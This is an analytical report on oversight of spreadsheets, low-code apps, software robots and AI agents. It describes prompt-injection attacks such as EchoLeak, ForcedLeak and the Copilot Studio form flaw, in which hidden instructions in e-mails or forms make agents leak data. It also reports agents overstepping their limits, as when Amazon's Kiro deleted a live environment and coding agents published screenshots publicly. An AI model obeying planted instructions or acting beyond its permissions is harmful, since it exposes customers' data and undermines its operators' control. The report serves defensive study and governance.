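According to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), JPMorgan's internal investigation found that the bank's own Model Review Group had called the manual process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation. According to the bank's report, as quoted by the consultancy Calleam, staff copied data into the spreadsheets without enough quality control, and the model's developer had never built one of this type.

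One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the model understate the risk. The spreadsheet explains only part of the loss, because the traders chose the positions. But the case shows that a review can identify a weakness and still have no effect if nobody is required to fix it before the tool goes into use.

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, had already issued guidance on such models in 2011, telling banks to keep an inventory of their models and validate them. According to Mitratech's *Governing the Invisible*, most banks applied the guidance to their formal models, but far fewer applied it to the thousands of spreadsheets that fed them. Mitratech sells software for governing spreadsheets, so it has a reason to stress the gap.

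In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes a model inventory as common industry practice. Its definition of a model excludes both simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, but a spreadsheet that calculates value at risk would still count because it applies statistical theory. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

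Some of the guidance's principles would suit agents well. It grades a model by its purpose and by how much depends on its output, and it advises further analysis before a bank puts a model to a new use. That advice would cover a purchasing tool that somebody starts using on job applicants. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and tells banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems. The supervisors said in April that they would soon ask for information about how banks use them.

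### The Power Apps exposure

Power Apps is Microsoft's low-code tool for building business apps. In 2021, customers could use it to make portals, which are public websites that collect and display data. Many health departments used portals for Covid-19 vaccination and contact tracing.

A portal's lists showed records from tables. The app's author could set permissions on a table, but they did not apply to a list until the author also switched on a separate setting for that list, which was off by default. If the author left that setting off and turned on the list's data feed, which let other software read the list, anyone could download the records without logging in. The feeds were easy to find because their web addresses followed a standard pattern.

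The security company UpGuard found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. *By Design* (UpGuard, 2021) reports that the company notified 47 organisations of exposed personal information, totalling 38 million records, including job applicants' Social Security numbers. The total is for records rather than people, and exposure does not prove theft. Logs showed that only UpGuard had downloaded Indiana's data, but the state had to get those logs from Microsoft.

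Microsoft's documentation correctly described the setting and warned about it, but several government bodies told UpGuard that security reviews of their apps had missed the problem. Microsoft's own staff missed it too, and one of the company's portals exposed 332,000 records of people on its global payroll. These were finished apps with fixed behaviour, which should be easier to review than agents.

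UpGuard reported the problem on 24 June 2021, and five days later Microsoft closed the case, saying the behaviour was "by design". After UpGuard contacted many of the affected organisations itself, Microsoft notified its government cloud customers, released a tool that checks portals for open lists, and turned on table permissions by default in new portals. Owners of existing portals still had to check their own settings.

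Site authors could still expose data after the default changed. In September 2024, Costello (*Microsoft Power Pages*, 2024) found several million sensitive records exposed on sites built with the successor to portals. In nearly all cases, someone had given outside visitors access to every row of a table. The product shows a warning icon beside that permission when it applies to visitors who have not logged in. One contractor exposed data on more than 1.1 million employees of Britain's National Health Service.

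Microsoft also offered a way to hide sensitive columns, such as home addresses, but it took five steps to set up, and none of the sites Costello tested used it. UpGuard and Costello searched in different ways, so their totals do not show whether exposure fell after 2021. Their findings still show that a safe default protects data only until somebody changes it, and that a warning may not prevent the change.

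### The remedies and the evidence for them

Microsoft's *The CIO Playbook to Governing AI Agents in a Low-Code World* recommends the remedies the company developed for low-code tools. It advises organisations to list every tool with its owner, keep experiments and important work in separate environments, and restrict connectors. It also recommends a central team, which Microsoft calls a center of excellence, to write standards, train authors and answer their questions.

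These steps are sensible, but the playbook offers little evidence that they reduce harm. It reports that 230,000 organisations have used Copilot Studio, which measures sales rather than safety. Its forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 comes from research that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft does not compare exposed records or abandoned tools before and after a company adopted the steps, which would be a better test.

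Audits of US government software robots provide more direct evidence. These robots imitate a person at a computer, repeating fixed steps such as copying data, filling in forms and sending e-mails. Specialist teams often build them, so they should be easier to control than tools built by thousands of ordinary staff.

An inventory is useful only if somebody checks it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported 14 software robots that saved 13,644 hours of work a year, but its inspector general found seven, which saved 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023).

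The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had 119 active software robots in December 2022. Its policy required automatic monitoring for unusual activity, weekly checks of each robot's logs and a yearly review of each robot. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that GSA had done none of these and that the people who ran the robots could not open the logs.

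While the audit was under way, GSA deleted all three requirements from its policy. Managers said that many of the rules had been unrealistic. That was a reasonable objection to the weekly checks, which would have required about 6,200 log reviews a year. The yearly review would have required only 119, so dropping it is harder to defend. GSA replied that its other controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. In effect, GSA was relying on limits in the platform instead of reviewing each robot.

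GSA also had no procedure for retiring robots. It had retired 24, and 55 of the 56 people assigned to run them kept their access for longer than the 14 days that the auditors said GSA's access control policy allowed. Almost ten months after GSA retired a robot that handled sensitive personal data, seven people could still use it. The programme's director said that the people who set it up had not thought about how to retire robots.

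GSA fixed some of these problems. GSA OIG lists four of its seven recommendations as open, but the one on removing access is not among them. GSA had also claimed, without checking with users, that its robots saved 240,000 hours a year. An earlier audit had told the agency to measure the savings and track the costs, and GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found that the agency had dealt with both points. So an organisation can add controls later, although GSA had only about a hundred robots and was under pressure from outside auditors.

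### Which lessons apply to agents

Microsoft's playbook has a section titled "Low-code Lessons Apply Directly to Agents". The company's own IT organisation found it easy to extend its low-code rules to Copilot Studio, which uses the same kind of connectors. Microsoft also suggests that agents require a login by default, so that nobody creates the equivalent of an open portal, an agent that strangers can use.

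The claim holds for problems that do not depend on how the software makes decisions. Agents, like spreadsheets, lose their owners when staff leave, and copying either one spreads its mistakes. Thorne and Collins report that an error in a design spreadsheet for an Edinburgh children's hospital went unnoticed for eight years and led to £16 million of repairs.

Users borrowing someone else's access is also an old problem. IBM's *Powering up* reports that until 2024, sharing a Power App could also share its maker's connection to other systems, and with it the maker's authority. HUD's inspector general recommended in *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) that robots working alongside a person use that person's own rights. Microsoft has not fully applied this lesson to its own agent builder, Copilot Studio, which still lets makers lend their credentials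 to an agent's users unless an administrator forbids it.

The claim is weaker for testing. Suppose the recruiter had built a low-code flow, a fixed series of steps that starts when an application arrives. The flow saves the CV, looks up the applicant's full name in the personnel system, writes any dates of employment in a spreadsheet and sends a standard acknowledgement. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to look up the finance staff, the flow saves it but has no step that interprets the text, so the instruction has no effect.

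A tester can also try every route through a small flow. A flow with five yes-or-no choices has at most 32 routes (2⁵). An agent that takes ten steps and can choose any of four tools at each has 1,048,576 possible sequences (4¹⁰), before counting different search terms and recipients. Most of these will never happen, since agents tend to repeat the same paths, but a tester cannot be sure which ones will.

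A flow can still do a lot of damage, because it repeats the same mistake for all 400 applicants. But someone who notices the mistake can reproduce it, correct the step and run the flow again. If the agent misreads one CV, it may read the same CV correctly the next time, so the recruiter cannot tell whether a change to the instructions fixed the problem.

Simple checks on totals still work for both. Thorne and Collins recommend comparing a spreadsheet's output with a figure from another source before anyone acts on it. The recruiter could check that 400 applications led to ten invitations and 390 refusals, each to a different applicant. This would reveal a lost application or a duplicate e-mail, but not an unfair ranking.

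The recruiter could also combine the two designs. A flow would carry out the lookups and send the e-mails in a fixed order, and a language model would do only the scoring. A hidden instruction in a CV might raise the applicant's score, but it could not make the flow open another file or send e-mail to another address. The recruiter would lose some flexibility, such as the agent's ability to deal with an applicant who has changed names, but the company could test everything except the scoring almost as thoroughly as it could test an ordinary flow.

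Microsoft's playbook acknowledges that agents choosing their own steps differ from traditional apps. It contrasts the "static logic" of apps with the "dynamic behavior" of agents, and says that agents need continuous monitoring where apps had manual oversight. Platforms now automatically record much of what agents do, which makes monitoring easier than it was for GSA's robots, but someone still has to investigate what the monitoring flags. GSA never managed to do that for its 119 robots, which followed fixed steps, and staff on GenAI.mil built that many agents in about an hour.

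## Security failures in agent builders and where they could have been stopped

Since the start of 2025, researchers have found security flaws in office assistants and agent builders. Vendors generally fixed them before any known exploitation. In a few other cases, agents did damage with no attacker involved. Together, these cases allow a rough test of which level of oversight would have helped.

### An unread e-mail in Microsoft 365 Copilot

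In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could read the e-mail along with internal files and leak the files' contents. The flaw, called EchoLeak, was in Copilot itself and did not depend on any user-built agent.

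Microsoft already had a filter for hidden instructions, another that removed links to outside websites, and a list of addresses from which Copilot's answers could load content. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

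More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Many had presumably reviewed it first, but outside researchers found the flaw. Reviewers already had the right categories to check. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to NIST security controls that FedRAMP also uses, such as least privilege and limits on where information can flow. But an assessor could have confirmed that Copilot had a filter for outside links without discovering a way around it.

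On 3 December 2026 the same team, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more Copilot flaws in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), all of which allowed attacks that began with an e-mail. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack used a different feature to get data out: displaying images, creating files or running code. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. A reviewer who had checked in 2025 that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak would have learned little about these other ways to get data out.

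### Forms that anyone could fill in

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. In July 2025, Noma Security told Salesforce about a flaw in the platform, later named ForcedLeak. An outsider could plant instructions in data that an agent would read, and the agent could then send customer records to the outsider's server. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included expired ones, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, and an attacker could have exploited one of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the expired address again and enforced the list for its agents.

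In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the list as a defence for when a prompt injection has succeeded. It therefore works even if the model fails to detect the attack. However, when an administrator adds an address for one agent, Salesforce allows that address across the customer's whole organisation, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

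In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed similar flaws in two agent builders, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that text typed into a form could make an agent e-mail customer data to an attacker. The Agentforce form was open to the public. The earlier fix for ForcedLeak, a list of trusted web addresses, did not block e-mail, so data could still leak that way.

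Microsoft patched the Copilot Studio flaw in January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a copy of the vulnerability record, lists an official fix and no exploitation. The small news site Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, a claim that needs confirmation. The site also reported that Salesforce had fixed the scenario Capsule described and now requires a person to confirm agents' e-mail actions by default. With that setting on, the recruiter's agent could not reject 390 people without a person's confirmation.

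### Impersonation in ServiceNow

A flaw in ServiceNow affected the company's AI agents and the interface to its chatbot. According to the company's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The attacker did not need to mislead a language model. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts on 30 October 2025 and supplied patches to customers who run their own. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official vulnerability record, appeared on 12 January. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. The fault was in ServiceNow's own code, so customers could not have found it by reading their agents' instructions.

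### Settings that makers chose

Other weaknesses come from the people who build agents. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed ten mistakes it sees in real Copilot Studio agents, including sharing an agent with the whole company and letting it use its maker's permissions.

Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent that a support team member connects to a company database. The maker decides the agent does not need a login because only colleagues will use it. Anyone with the link can then ask it questions. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely receive a signal when somebody creates one. It counts more than half of the ten mistakes in this one agent, but does not give figures for how many real agents have them or how much data they have exposed.

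Administrators can forbid agents that don't require users to log in, and Microsoft provides searches that find existing ones. Platform limits are harder to enforce if an agent can call a web address directly, because such calls often bypass the checks built into connectors. Administrators who have sorted the available connectors therefore also have to restrict direct web requests.

The closest match to the recruiter's agent comes from Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, which copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Any incoming e-mail could start the agent. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that a message with hidden instructions made the copy send customer data to the attacker. The demonstration showed that the design was dangerous, but it isn't evidence that anyone had stolen data from McKinsey.

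An agent can do harm without an outbound channel. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates a simple prompt injection that made a travel-booking agent disclose credit card details and book a trip for $0. A limit on outgoing e-mail would not have prevented the $0 booking.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is Amazon's own coding agent, not one made with an agent builder, but this case involves the same problem of borrowed permissions. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, reported a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

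Amazon blamed user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls. In a statement, the company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It said that only a tool for tracking cloud costs went down, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. Kiro normally needs two people to approve such changes but had its operator's permissions, according to Briefly's summary of press coverage, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

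The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But the engineers presumably did not want it deleted, and an agent that chooses its own steps can use excessive permissions to do damage that nobody requested. As GeekWire points out, Amazon also sells such tools, so it has a reason to play down their part in an outage.

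The dispute over whether a second outage occurred is sharper. Amazon called the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false", yet The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident affected an internal system. After the December outage, Amazon required peer review for access to its live production systems.

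### Screenshots that agents published

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public repositories (shared folders of files) on GitHub. The screenshots came from developers at more than 300 organisations and included customers' billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*).

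Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked AI agents to show how a change looked before and after. The agents' GitHub tool could not attach pictures to a proposed change, so the agents put the pictures in new public repositories and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, where checks on the company's GitHub account could not find it. Security scanners also tend to read text and miss what is in a picture.

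An agent at Meta gave an engineer faulty guidance, and the engineer's changes exposed sensitive company and user data to other employees for about two hours, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026). Because the engineer made the changes, a run-time check on the agent would have covered only an answer to a question.

### How each level would have done

The table covers seven of these cases. "Yes" and "no" are based on what the vendor or researchers published, while "likely", "possibly" and "unlikely" are judgements. Each verdict applies to an organisation that used only that level of oversight and had it in place before the failure.

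| Case | Product review | Platform limits | Agent review | Use rule | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Unlikely: many customers had approved Copilot without finding the flaw | Likely: Copilot could have kept outsiders' e-mail apart from internal files | No: the flaw did not involve a user-built agent | Unlikely: employees were asking ordinary questions | No: the attack got past the filters in use |
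| ForcedLeak in Agentforce | Possibly: a tester might have noticed the expired address | Yes: Salesforce fixed it by enforcing its list of addresses | Possibly: a reviewer might have asked why outsiders' text reached the agent | Unlikely: handling sales enquiries looks low-risk | Likely: software could have blocked an unknown destination |
| Form flaw in Copilot Studio | Possibly: a test with a hostile form might have found it | Likely: administrators can restrict e-mail actions | Likely: the form, customer data and e-mail were all in one agent | Unlikely: handling a form looks low-risk | Likely: a person could have refused a strange recipient |
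| Impersonation in ServiceNow | Possibly: security testers look for such flaws | Unlikely: limits would only have reduced the damage | No: the fault was in ServiceNow's code | Unlikely: intruders ignore rules for staff | Unlikely: requests would seem to come from an entitled user |
| Help-desk agent without a login | No: the maker chose the setting later | Yes: administrators can forbid it | Yes: Microsoft's search finds such agents | Unlikely: answering help-desk questions looks low-risk | Unlikely: each answer would look normal |
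| Kiro outage | Unlikely: Amazon blames its access settings | Likely: narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion | Possibly: a reviewer might have noticed the borrowed permissions | Likely: a rule could require a second person for changes to live systems | Likely: a person could have refused the deletion |
| Published screenshots | Unlikely: nobody had designed this behaviour | Possibly: limits on the agent might work, but company GitHub settings miss personal accounts | Unlikely: asking for screenshots looks harmless | Unlikely: developers were doing ordinary work | Likely: software could have held the creation of a public repository |

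Platform limits appear most effective in these cases, partly because vendors fixed the flaws. Salesforce could enforce a list of addresses for every customer, but it could not decide which uses each customer should allow. Vendors will therefore usually fix a flaw by changing the platform, even where another kind of oversight would also have worked.

The time vendors take to fix flaws is a better argument for limits. Salesforce took 42 days after Noma's report to deploy its fix for ForcedLeak, and Microsoft took 52 for the Copilot Studio form flaw. Customers generally do not hear of such a flaw until the vendor has fixed it, so until then only the limits they have already set protect them.

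Customers' product reviews did not clearly prevent any of the seven failures. But Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow fixed the product for most of their customers, who did not have to repair their agents one by one. This supports a modest version of product approval, in which reviewers accept that they will miss flaws, and so look closely at how quickly the vendor fixes them.

Whether a run-time check would have stopped an attack depends on what it examines. Copilot's filters had to detect malicious text and links, whereas a check on an e-mail's recipient works however the attack is worded. Copilot Studio already has a place for such a check, since Microsoft (2026) describes in a January post how its security software can allow or block each tool action before it takes effect. The help-desk agent would still be a problem, because its maker intended every action it takes.

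Agent review helps most when the danger is visible in the agent's configuration. A reviewer who saw McKinsey's design could have asked why any stranger's e-mail should start an agent with access to customer records.

### What the sample leaves out

In most of these cases, researchers demonstrated a flaw, and the vendor is often the source of the claim that nobody exploited it. GCVE lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, which means that only Microsoft runs it, so customers cannot inspect its servers. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. A vendor's report of "no known exploitation" is good news, but it is weaker evidence than a search of every customer's logs.

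Incident collections can blur the difference between possible and actual harm. The title of the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests real leaks, and its AI-generated summary calls Capsule's findings "incidents", but the record for the Copilot Studio flaw lists no exploitation. Counting such an entry alongside the Kiro outage would mix the two kinds of harm.

Severity scores do not solve this problem either. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a Copilot flaw that could expose emails and files after a single click. Varonis called it critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Microsoft lowered its score because a user had to click, while the database judged that the flaw required no user action.

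Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, so these cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Reid and colleagues write that there is often no consensus even on how to describe single-agent failures or estimate how often they occur. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, and its description of the list emphasizes damage to production environments, which people notice because something stops working.

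Researchers also look mainly for ways an outsider can get data out. Many of them work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, which influences the flaws they search for. The flaws they report can still be real, and a vendor's patch is good evidence that one is. Office 365 IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of these companies' reports because so many are overhyped, but it still found Zenity's demonstration sobering.

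This largely explains why use rules do so badly in the table. If the recruiter's agent marks applicants down for sick leave, a researcher has no vulnerability to report to Microsoft, because the software has worked correctly. Microsoft warns that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. The conditions for such harm probably already exist in many companies. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) covers a warning about agents that can reach personnel data, although access does not show that an agent has treated anyone unfairly.

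The people harmed will find it hard to notice. Suppose eight of the 400 applicants are former employees with sick leave on file, and the agent rejects all eight because of it. If the company had instead drawn its ten interviewees at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of the eight would have been chosen. The results from one vacancy are therefore very weak evidence of a problem, even to someone who can see all of them. The same thing would have to happen at about 15 similar vacancies before the chance of random selection producing it every time fell below 5%. An applicant sees only their own refusal, and the employer has all the results but no outage or missing data that would prompt it to check them.
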